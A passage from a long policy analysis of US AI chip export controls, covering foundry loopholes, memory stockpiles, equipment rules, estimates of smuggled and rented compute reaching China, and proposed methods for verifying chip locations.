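An April 2026 report by the House Select Committee on China called this limit a fundamental flaw, because a Chinese designer could stay just under it and still get a chip faster than US rules allow. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, so a chip with 30 billion transistors and the same efficiency would have a TPP of about 5,900, above the main threshold of 4,800. A small chip might be less efficient, but even with a TPP well below 5,900 it could be restricted for its performance density. The thresholds would still apply to such a chip, but the foundry would again be relying on the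 designer to report its speed.

The vetted-designer route depends on paperwork that BIS can inspect. Authorised designers go through identity checks, and foundries file quarterly reports. In April 2026 BIS (2026) extended the deadline for designers to apply for approval to December 31, 2026. After that date, applicants may count as authorised for 180 days.

### A presumption without a licence requirement

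The foundry rule set out how manufacturers should classify a chip but did not itself require a licence. The worldwide licence requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published a day earlier. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* judged that the two rules together closed most of the loopholes. When BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, a foundry could argue that exporting a presumed restricted chip to Singapore, for example, no longer required a licence. The same drafting problem had put the headquarters test in doubt.

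BIS's guidance of May 31, 2026, settled the question for sales to Chinese subsidiaries but did not mention foundries. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official who had criticised BIS over those sales, warned that a front company could still order custom chips. On June 8, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, asked BIS to deal with such orders (Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026)).

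Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a July 17 letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), that BIS had recreated the conditions Huawei exploited. She pointed out that BIS first posted its June guidance under a file name beginning with "fdd", the usual abbreviation for the foundry rule, and then renamed the file. That suggests BIS had at least considered covering foundries. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler testified that supplying advanced AI chips to a Chinese front company would violate US controls, but did not confirm that BIS was enforcing the worldwide licence requirement.

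There is little public evidence that anyone used this opening. John Moolenaar, the House committee's chairman, wrote in August that to the committee's knowledge TSMC and other foundries had followed the rule throughout. Foundries had good reason to be careful while TSMC was under investigation. Moolenaar was concerned that a manufacturer might change its reading of the rule or use the ambiguity as a defence.

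### What the November 2026 rule changed

BIS responded in the same rule that restricted remote access. Transistor counts no longer rebut the presumption for designers that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in D:1, D:4, D:5 or the five countries with a high risk of diversion. 이 (2026), in the South Korean trade newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, says the rule targets Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia that split a design into pieces below the transistor limit and order them from Korean or Taiwanese foundries. A customer such as Sophgo would now have to satisfy BIS as well as TSMC.

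Legitimate small designers in Malaysia or Singapore bear part of the burden, because they often lacked approved status and relied on the transistor check. A designer that cannot get vetted needs a licence for each chip that it presumably could have had made without one a month earlier. The manufacturers that served these designers also bear part of the burden. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are South Korean, including Samsung.

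Designers elsewhere can still use all three routes. A front company in Japan that hides its Chinese owner could still have a foundry or packager count transistors. The rule also repealed the worldwide licence requirement, and it is less clear what a foundry must now do under the presumption when it delivers to a designer outside the listed countries. Morrison Foerster advises foundries and packagers to reassess their customer checks and consider commenting on the rule.

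### Memory bought early or inside other products

An AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory chips mounted next to the computing die. Without it, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron, make nearly all HBM. BIS first restricted sales of HBM to China in December 2024, more than two years after it restricted AI chips.

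Chinese buyers could therefore stockpile it lawfully. SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei had accumulated about 13 million stacks, mainly from Samsung. The 910C uses eight stacks, so that would be enough for about 1.6 million processors, slightly more than the TSMC dies could supply. The estimate may be far off, but TechInsights found Korean memory in the 910C, which confirms that Huawei had a supply.

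Once memory is packaged with a processor, the finished product falls under the chip thresholds, which ignore memory. A slow chip with a lot of memory could therefore enter China without a licence, and a buyer might want it mainly for the memory. SemiAnalysis alleged that some companies were assembling products to get memory into China this way. BIS could narrow the gap by counting the memory inside a chip as well as its speed, much as it did when it capped memory bandwidth in its January 2026 policy on the H200.

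### American, Dutch and Japanese rules on equipment

China could avoid foreign foundries if its own factories, called fabs, could make advanced chips in volume. To do that, it needs equipment from a few companies in three countries. The Dutch company ASML leads in lithography, which prints circuit patterns with light, while Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan make much of the rest.

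The three governments' strictest common control is on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced kind. The Netherlands has kept those machines out of China since 2019, and the House committee credits this with preventing China from making 5-nanometre chips at scale. The rules for older deep ultraviolet machines are looser, and many apply only to fabs that make advanced chips or to named companies, so a supplier can send the same machine to another Chinese fab. A fab can print finer patterns with an older machine by exposing each layer several times, so a plant that bought its tools for ordinary chips can later use them for advanced ones.

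Chinese fabs bought heavily while they could. The committee found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from the leading foreign suppliers. China's share of ASML's deep ultraviolet sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Most of these purchases were lawful. Five Chinese companies already under US restrictions were among the suppliers' largest customers between 2022 and 2024.

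The United States can control exports of foreign-made machines through its foreign direct product rules. In December 2024, BIS added two such rules for chipmaking equipment, along with controls on 24 more types of tool. But it exempted equipment shipped from countries with their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands. Those governments license exports according to their own lists, and Japan's has covered 23 types of equipment since July 2023. A Dutch supplier can therefore ship a machine to a Chinese fab that an American supplier may not serve. In April, Moolenaar (2026) asked the State Department to press the Netherlands over planned lithography shipments to advanced Chinese fabs, and to prepare an American rule that would cover them if the Dutch did not act.

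Parts and servicing are harder to control than new machines. Lithography tools need constant repairs, software updates and replacement parts. The Financial Times reported in December 2025 that Chinese fabs had used second-hand components and outside engineers to upgrade older ASML machines, which let them sustain 7-nanometre production without buying new restricted tools. American inspectors cannot easily check for such upgrades, because visits need permission from the Chinese authorities, can take weeks or months to arrange and take place under escort. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress, would ban servicing any tool subject to the EAR in an advanced Chinese fab, even if the original sale was legal.

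BIS has heavily fined at least one equipment supplier. Applied Materials paid more than $252 million in February 2026 over 56 unlawful re-exports of equipment to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, which is on the Entity List. The fine was the legal maximum, twice the equipment's value of about $126 million (Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026)).

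When controls name manufacturers one at a time, an unlisted manufacturer can take over the restricted work. Reuters reported that Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, was preparing a 7-nanometre line in Shanghai, and the plant was on neither the Entity List nor the allies' lists in April 2026. That month the Commerce Department sent letters limiting sales of equipment to Hua Hong. According to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), Hua Hong was reportedly due to take over some of SMIC's contracts to make AI chips for Huawei. A fab may already have most of its tools by the time officials recognise it as advanced.

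### What limits Chinese production now

Foreign dies and memory probably account for a large part of Huawei's AI chips to date. US officials estimated that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, so a million processors' worth of TSMC dies would equal about five years of production at that rate. In a December 2025 press release, the House Select Committee on China went further, saying the evidence suggested that Huawei's flagship chip "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea" (*Moolenaar*, 2025). TechInsights' samples show this for some chips but cannot show it for all of them.

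Estimates of later production differ by a factor of ten or more. The letter behind that release, from the House Select Committee on China (2025), cites a press report that White House officials based their decision to allow H200 sales partly on a forecast of "a few million" 910C processors in 2026. Making two million would take four million dies and 16 million memory stacks. Both figures exceed the estimated stockpiles, even if Huawei had used none of them, so the forecast requires large new supplies.

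Memory is probably the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. The committee reported in April 2026 that ChangXin Memory Technologies, China's main memory producer, had not reached mass production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). All three foreign suppliers had warned that demand in 2026 would exceed supply, so smugglers would have to outbid American buyers. If a Chinese company managed to mass-produce HBM, the limit would ease quickly, because Huawei already has a processor design that can use it.

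The output of computing dies is the other limit. The committee says SMIC has yet to make advanced logic chips in volume, though its report also describes Chinese fabs sustaining 7-nanometre production for phones and AI chips. Both can be true if output is small or many dies are faulty. Repeated exposures slow production and make errors more likely, so each additional machine, spare part and service visit raises output. China's own toolmakers, such as Naura and AMEC, are moving equipment onto more advanced lines but still trail foreign suppliers in most categories.

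## How much computing power has passed through the gaps

Nobody publishes a count of the AI chips that Chinese companies use. Researchers estimate the number from court papers, trade statistics, company filings and news reports, and most of them give their estimates in H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's theoretical speed at 8 bits by that of Nvidia's H100, so an H200 counts as 1, an H20 as 0.15 and a B200 as about 2.5. Like TPP, the unit leaves out memory, so it understates how useful the H20 is for inference.

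### Smuggled chips

The best-documented cases involve a tiny amount of computing power. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS searched only six months of government records and counted only chips that a document named, so the true figure is almost certainly much higher.

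CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, smuggling supplied about 10% of the training capacity that China acquired that year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, says China legally bought about a million Nvidia chips in 2024, while Huawei made about 200,000. Most of the legal purchases were weakened models, however, and a million H20s amount to only 150,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch converts the CNAS median to about 103,000 H100e, so smuggling may have supplied an amount of computing power comparable to legal sales.

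Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100e in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One of its two methods starts with exports. Epoch listed alleged cases amounting to about 282,000 H100e, discounted them for false allegations and chips that never arrived, and scaled up for undetected smuggling. It assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, partly because research on tax evasion suggests a similar rate, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This assumption is the main reason for the wide range. Every 100,000 H100e that investigators find implies a total of 1 million at a 10% detection rate, but only 125,000 at 80%.

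Epoch also multiplied the number of dealers in China by their yearly sales. For 2024 it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Journalists can find dealers because selling these chips is legal in China and dealers want customers. Companies that arrange their own imports are harder to find, and Epoch could only guess at their share. The dealer method gave a median of 700,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 from the method based on alleged exports.

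Two cases, the Supermicro servers and Megaspeed, make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged exports. Megaspeed's share, about 111,000 H100e, is some 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find when it audited the company in late 2025. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips at other sites. Megaspeed denies smuggling. If Nvidia is right, the alleged total falls to about 171,000 H100e, and Epoch's estimate should fall too. Grunewald also relays a claim from two unnamed people that a Megaspeed executive helped move about 240,000 banned chips into China. If true, this would raise the estimate, though some of those chips may already be in Epoch's list.

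ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the total at 452,000 H100e. Its median estimate for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Supermicro charges, so a single case can change the figure by almost a third. The rough agreement between CNAS, ChinaTalk and Epoch is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch used part of the CNAS method.

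Writing in SemiAnalysis in December 2026, Nanos and colleagues used different evidence and reached a larger estimate, that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. They see far more GPUs leaving factories than they can find in data centres outside China. They also compare trade statistics. China records the country where a server was made, while Taiwan records the next country it goes to, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia counts as trade from Taiwan to China only in China's figures. China reports server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Ordinary servers take such detours too, but servers from Indonesia and Malaysia had average prices of $350,000 to $450,000, which Nanos and colleagues say only AI servers reach.

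They estimate the trade visible in these statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips, or 550,000 H100e if all were B200s. Some of the trade may be lawful. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have reached mainland China under the licences available since December 2025. At the same price, servers with that many chips would cost about $2 billion. Trade statistics miss chips that importers declare as something else.

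How many H100e 1.5 gigawatts represents depends on which chips use the power. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* converts it to up to 1.5 million GPUs, or one kilowatt each. An H100 in a working server draws closer to 1.3 kilowatts, which would mean about 1.1 million H100e. Newer chips provide more computing power per watt. Grunewald calculates that the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers would need more than 100 megawatts, and Epoch counts them as about 141,000 H100e. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would power up to 2.1 million H100e. Both 1.1 million and 2.1 million exceed Epoch's median, though SemiAnalysis also includes chips that arrived in 2026.

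China could house that many chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of Chinese data centres for all uses. But *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the AI capacity of Huawei's Horinger campus, one of China's largest AI sites, at up to 286 megawatts, about a fifth of 1.5 gigawatts. Smuggled chips on that scale would probably be spread over many sites.

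### Rented chips

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 1.03 million H100e in foreign data centres, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It added up known clusters, the largest of them a ByteDance and Oracle project in Johor, Malaysia, and applied a guessed multiplier to account for clusters it had not found. ChinaTalk asked the four big American cloud companies how much of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

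In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The chips amount to about 37,500 H100e, 45 times what the remote access rule now allows without a licence. Carnegie also reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) starts from the stock of American cloud chips instead, and calculates that if Chinese customers rented even a modest share of it, China's computing power could already be more than 60% higher. This shows how large the route could be but does not measure actual rentals. ChinaTalk's estimates imply an increase of 56% over the chips inside China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which relays a South China Morning Post report,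 also gives about 1 million H100e for 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The forecast came out three weeks before BIS restricted such rentals.

### All routes compared

The table gives estimates in H100e. All are ChinaTalk's except Epoch's alternative figure for smuggling.

| Source of computing power | Median | 90% range | Basis | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Company filings | Leaves out the H200s sold since December 2025 |
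| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | CNAS figure for 2024 and a simulation of 2025 | Few confirmed cases |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Alleged cases and dealers' sales | Unknown detection rate |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Company reports | Chips may not reach their stated speed |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Known clusters and a multiplier | Cloud companies do not disclose customers |
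| Total, with ChinaTalk's smuggling figure | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | Sum of the routes | Includes chips that no longer work |

Based on these medians, smuggled and rented chips make up slightly more than half of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Grunewald puts the share at almost half. The total is about a seventh of the roughly 20 million H100e that leading chip designers have sold worldwide.

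Some of the "Chinese-made" chips also passed through a gap. Huawei's 910B and 910C account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's counts imply that these chips needed about 1.9 million computing dies. TSMC is estimated to have made nearly three million dies to the Sophgo design, so it could have supplied them all, although Chinese factories made some. If TSMC had supplied them all, about three-quarters of China's computing power would have depended on smuggling, renting or the foundry gap. Huawei's future output also depends partly on foreign supplies. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled memory.

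In a companion article, ChinaTalk checked the total by estimating how much computing power China's models need. The minimum was 558,000 H100e, which ChinaTalk raised to 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of the whole fleet is in use on average. At 40%, the estimate would be 1.4 million, so the match with the supply estimate depends on a usage rate that came largely from conversations.

### Whether closing one route moved buyers to another

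The clearest test of whether smuggling could replace legal sales came in April 2025, when the United States began to require a licence for the H20. Chinese companies had bought about 1.5 million H20s over roughly five quarters, or about 300,000 per quarter, with the computing power of about 45,000 H100e. Between that April and July, according to the Financial Times, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips, which Epoch converts to about 44,000 H100e. Smugglers therefore supplied roughly as much computing power in those months as H20 sales had in a quarter. But some of that smuggling would have happened anyway, and the roughly 24,000 smuggled chips could not replace the memory capacity of 300,000 H20s.

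Epoch estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The increase is poor evidence of a shift between routes, because Epoch assumed that some dealers sold more during the H20 ban. Newer chips also raised the total, since one B200 counts as 2.5 H100s.

Reopening a legal route has had little visible effect. About 40,000 H200s have arrived since December 2025, far fewer than the number of chips smugglers probably brought in during 2025. China has also restricted purchases of American chips, so this does not show whether large legal sales would put smugglers out of business.

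Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises a Reuters report, based on three unnamed people, that some Chinese companies had contacted foreign data centres to reserve capacity before the November 2026 rule took effect, and that a large Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing the same. Contracts signed in such a rush can make demand look higher just before a rule takes effect and lower just after.

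Within three weeks of the rule taking effect, smugglers were reportedly looking for chips in Europe. *Chinese smugglers turn to Europe as Nvidia ends shipments to Southeast Asia* (Morales, 2026) also reports a GPU shortage in China that threatened to slow AI development. If both reports are right, the trade moved and total supply fell, at least for a time. It is too early to measure by how much. Shipments already on their way on November 19 may still arrive until December 21, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

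Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates the combined effect of strict US enforcement against rentals and smuggling and an end to H200 licences for China. With these measures, American computing power in 2027 would be 12 times the amount available to Chinese firms, instead of 6 times. This implies that the closed routes would otherwise supply about half of China's computing power. By 2030 the ratio could rise to 17 or fall to 5, depending on how fast China's own chip production grows.

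### Where Chinese companies trained their models

The best evidence concerns foreign data centres. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment. The distance to China matters little for training if the cluster is in one place, because its chips mainly exchange data with each other. ChinaTalk nonetheless doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips for large-scale training, citing the delay in sending data over long distances. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle than distance.

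Other evidence identifies the hardware but not its location. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces could come from chips smuggled into China or from chips rented legally in Malaysia.

A White House official accused Moonshot AI of using chips in Thailand, but Grunewald cites Chinese financing filings describing banned Nvidia servers that Moonshot rents inside China. A drone distributor owns the servers, which it bought from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

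Training takes only a small part of the total. ChinaTalk's study of demand allowed about 128,000 H100e for training and research, less than 5% of its 2.8 million. Smuggling or renting alone could have supplied that much, even at the low end of the estimates. An estimate of China's total computing power is therefore a poor guide to what a particular developer could train, and even a modest amount of smuggled or rented computing power can matter a great deal if one company gets most of it.

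### Whether the controls fail or bind

Chinese models trail the best American ones by several months or more, according to the Brookings Institution. People who think the controls have failed point out that this is a short lag after four years of restrictions. They argue that the controls led Chinese engineers to economise on computing power and reduced American companies' sales. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes Chinese developers catching up despite having less computing power, by using it more efficiently.

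Others argue that the controls work where the government enforces them. King notes that China is projected to own less than 5% as much computing power as America in 2026. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models' lag could reach nine months as export controls and measures against distillation take effect. If the gaps supplied half of China's computing power, a short lag is poor evidence that the controls would fail if those gaps were closed.

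Distillation makes the lag harder to interpret. Like Anthropic, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to abilities taken from American models. A developer that relies on distillation can stay close behind its rivals but would find it harder to overtake them.

China's lower spending is another possible explanation. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* puts China's investment in AI infrastructure at only 15–20% of the American level, so Chinese companies would have fewer chips even without controls. But if money were the only limit, China's share of computing power should be close to its share of spending. King's figure is below 5%, and ChinaTalk's counts imply that the chips inside China amount to about a tenth of those elsewhere. The comparison is rough, because the spending and computing figures cover different periods and spending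 includes buildings and power. Still, it suggests that Chinese companies get less computing power for their money, as one would expect if the controls force them to buy slower domestic chips or pay smugglers' prices.

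## Checking where chips are and who uses them

To apply the remote access rule to a data centre, BIS has to know how many advanced chips the site holds, who rents them and who owns each tenant. The exporter knows what it shipped, the cloud company knows who pays the bills, and a company registry may list the tenant's owners, but no agency routinely combines these facts. Information is also missing in smuggling cases. A technology fellow at IFP told AI Frontiers, in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up after the first export.

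Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, compare ten ways of collecting such facts that they think could work within about a year. The table lists seven of them, with the researchers' ratings of how reliably each would detect a violation. The ratings are based on judgement rather than tests.

| Method | What it measures | Who reports | Main weakness | Rating |
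|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Whether invoices, shipping papers and warehouse logs agree | Exporter, auditor or BIS | Forged papers; resellers' records held abroad | Low |
| Customer checks | A buyer's owners, directors and listings | Exporter | Shell companies; outdated ownership data | Medium |
| On-site inspection | Chips and serial numbers in the building | BIS or an auditor | Staged equipment | High |
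| Live video inspection | The same, seen remotely | BIS or an auditor | Faked video | Medium |
| Random return requests | Whether an owner can quickly produce a particular chip | Chip owner | Swapped serial numbers | High |
| Timing signals | How far a chip can be from a known server | Manufacturer, from the chip's replies | Chips that are switched off or in transit | High |
| Computing audits | Operations supplied to each tenant | Cloud company | Tenants who use several providers | Medium |

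### Identifying cloud customers

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders the proposal rested on, President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

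Unlike the new remote access rule, the proposal would have covered a Chinese company renting chips from an American provider in Virginia. But it would not have covered an independent Malaysian operator, whose Chinese tenants are the new rule's main target.

BIS relies on data centres to find those tenants through the ownership checks that its rule requires. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), had already described such checks as something the government expected in exchange for controlled chips. BIS treats the checks as part of complying with the licence requirement, so an operator that decides it needs no licence files no application explaining why, and BIS may learn of a mistake only if it investigates.

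Exporters now check buyers mostly by collecting documents from them. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald propose recording every beneficial owner's percentage stake, the directors' names and the addresses where the chips will run, then screening the names against government lists. Commercial software can do much of this, but its results are only as good as its ownership data. The checks also happen before the sale, so they cannot detect a buyer that later changes owners or takes on new tenants.

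The January 2026 policy on H200 sales to China relies on customer checks, which are harder to verify there. BIS requires the Chinese recipient to screen its remote users and keep out prohibited ones. BIS says it will routinely confirm the applicant's certifications, but it needs the Chinese authorities' permission to inspect a site in China.

### How timing signals locate a chip

An advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that identifies it. In a timing check, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip answers in a way that only the holder of its key could, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and each one has to go there and back, so:

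maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is about 2,000 kilometres away. A chip there would need at least about 20 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre, or 13 by radio. An answer within 10 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is outside mainland China. A slower answer doesn't show that the chip is in China, because congestion and indirect routes also cause delay.

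With several servers, an investigator can compare the distances and estimate a chip's position. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes one method that uses past delays to work out the most likely location. This can be more precise than a maximum distance, but it is easier to fool. Someone with an unusually fast private connection can make a chip appear closer than it is if the estimate assumes ordinary internet speeds, but not if the investigator relies on the maximum distance set by the speed of light.

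*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, concluded that signal timing is much less precise than GPS but harder to falsify, and precise enough for export controls. That is convincing for Singapore or Brazil, but less so for Hanoi, which is about 150 kilometres from the Chinese border. Even with a delay of only three milliseconds, the chip could still be in southern China, unless other servers nearby could rule that out.

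Researchers have tested a basic version of the location check on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They expect the work to take about one year, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four. It also warns that the H100's protection against reinstalling older software is probably too weak. If so, an owner could remove the location check after delivery, and a secure version might need new chips.

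The method also cannot track a chip in a crate or a warehouse, and it can give false results if someone takes over one of the servers or extracts a chip's key. Smugglers could also keep their chips offline. A missing response would be a useful signal only if the law required every chip to respond, and Nvidia has described its software as opt-in. Breakdowns would explain only a few missing responses. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would replace 45 a year, so several thousand missing responses would justify an inspection.

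Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared five groups of methods for locating chips, including GPS, video and mailed-in chips. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, said in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and timing signals were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timing signals. Feldgoise still recommended inspections as a supplement, especially for following up suspicious results.

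### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objections

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism". According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version unanimously in March 2026. By November, negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill, which almost always becomes law.

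The bill requires less than the debate about tracking suggests. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that timing signals are only one of several mechanisms the Commerce Department could choose, and that it could settle for "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that a company with advance notice can move equipment before the auditors arrive. The department would have up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, which would apply to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred. It would probably not cover smuggled chips already running in Chinese data centres.

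The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia staff had said in technical discussions, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. The prototype and Nvidia's product support Foster's account of the basic technique, but neither shows that it would withstand a determined smuggler.

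Nvidia has mainly objected in public to compulsory controls built into hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that back doors and kill switches would help hackers and hostile governments. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in its H20 chip, so the company also had Chinese sales to protect. Unlike a kill switch, a timing check does not let anyone turn a chip off, but it does add software that must communicate with the outside world. The R Street Institute argues in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that mandatory tracking would create a new target for attackers. It also complains that attaching the bill to defence legislation has limited debate.

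The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports tracking, replies that BIS could approve more exports if it could check where the chips went. This is plausible for the five countries to which exports now need a licence because of the risk of diversion. Tracking would help less with exports to data centres with large Chinese tenants, because a chip's location does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a server in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with links to China.

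### Inspections abroad and random returns

Inspectors compare the chips in a building with the exporter's records. BIS can send its own officers, but in Singapore, for example, it needs the company's consent. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS also accredit private auditors, which no scheme currently does.

According to prosecutors, the dummy servers in the Supermicro case carried manufacturers' labels and serial numbers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm. To detect such dummies, inspectors would have to switch on a sample of the servers and verify the chips' identity using their built-in keys.

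Video visits are cheaper than in-person ones, but AI can now generate convincing live video. An auditor can make faking a visit harder by giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack. Another option is to ask an owner to send particular chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A chip in Shenzhen would probably not reach the embassy in Kuala Lumpur in time. This check would require a central register of chips and their owners, which does not exist.

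A small sample can detect a large diversion if BIS selects the chips at random. Suppose a company has moved 10% of its chips to China. A sample of 30 would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>) of including at least one missing chip. If only 1% were missing, the chance would be 26%. That lower chance may be acceptable, since Feldgoise describes the aim of enforcement as breaking up large smuggling rings, not stopping every chip.

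Inspections also miss whatever companies do not declare. Avellar and Grunewald compare this with the 1980s, when the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks of known sites helped Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme go undetected. A data centre can pass every inspection while its owner smuggles chips through another company.

BIS also needs to follow chips on their way to a data centre, when timing signals do not work. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments that they considered likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report cited in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can show a shipment's route as well as its destination, but investigators must first suspect the shipment.

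### Company reports and informants

The monthly reports on chips for American-headquartered buyers in the five diversion-risk countries come from whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips, according to Morrison Foerster. They record deliveries, so they do not show where the chips are a few months later.

Regular inventory reports give inspectors more chances to notice that chips have been diverted. Under a scheme that BIS created in 2024, an approved foreign data centre can receive chips without a separate licence for each order (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). In return, it must keep an inventory and report to BIS twice a year. A company that diverted chips would have to keep listing them falsely for as long as it stayed in the scheme.

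Informants can reveal what neither a report nor a visit would, such as a private agreement to resell servers. BIS already uses tips and companies' disclosures of their own violations. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would pay informants 10–30% of the fines that resulted from their information. For a fine like Applied Materials' $252 million, an informant would receive $25 million to $76 million. The incentive to report a shell company in Malaysia with no American assets is much weaker, because BIS may never collect a fine. A minimum payment would help there, but it could attract more false tips.

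Investigators can find leads in public records without anyone's cooperation. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS study of smuggling, used Chinese government records to identify universities that had probably acquired restricted chips, and combined trade and company data to trace other routes. Such records are useful until buyers realise that foreigners read them and stop publishing the details.

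### What a data centre can know about its tenants

A cloud company knows how many chips each tenant has reserved and for how long, because it bills for them. It can also measure how hard the chips are working. An auditor can turn these records into an estimate of the total computing supplied:

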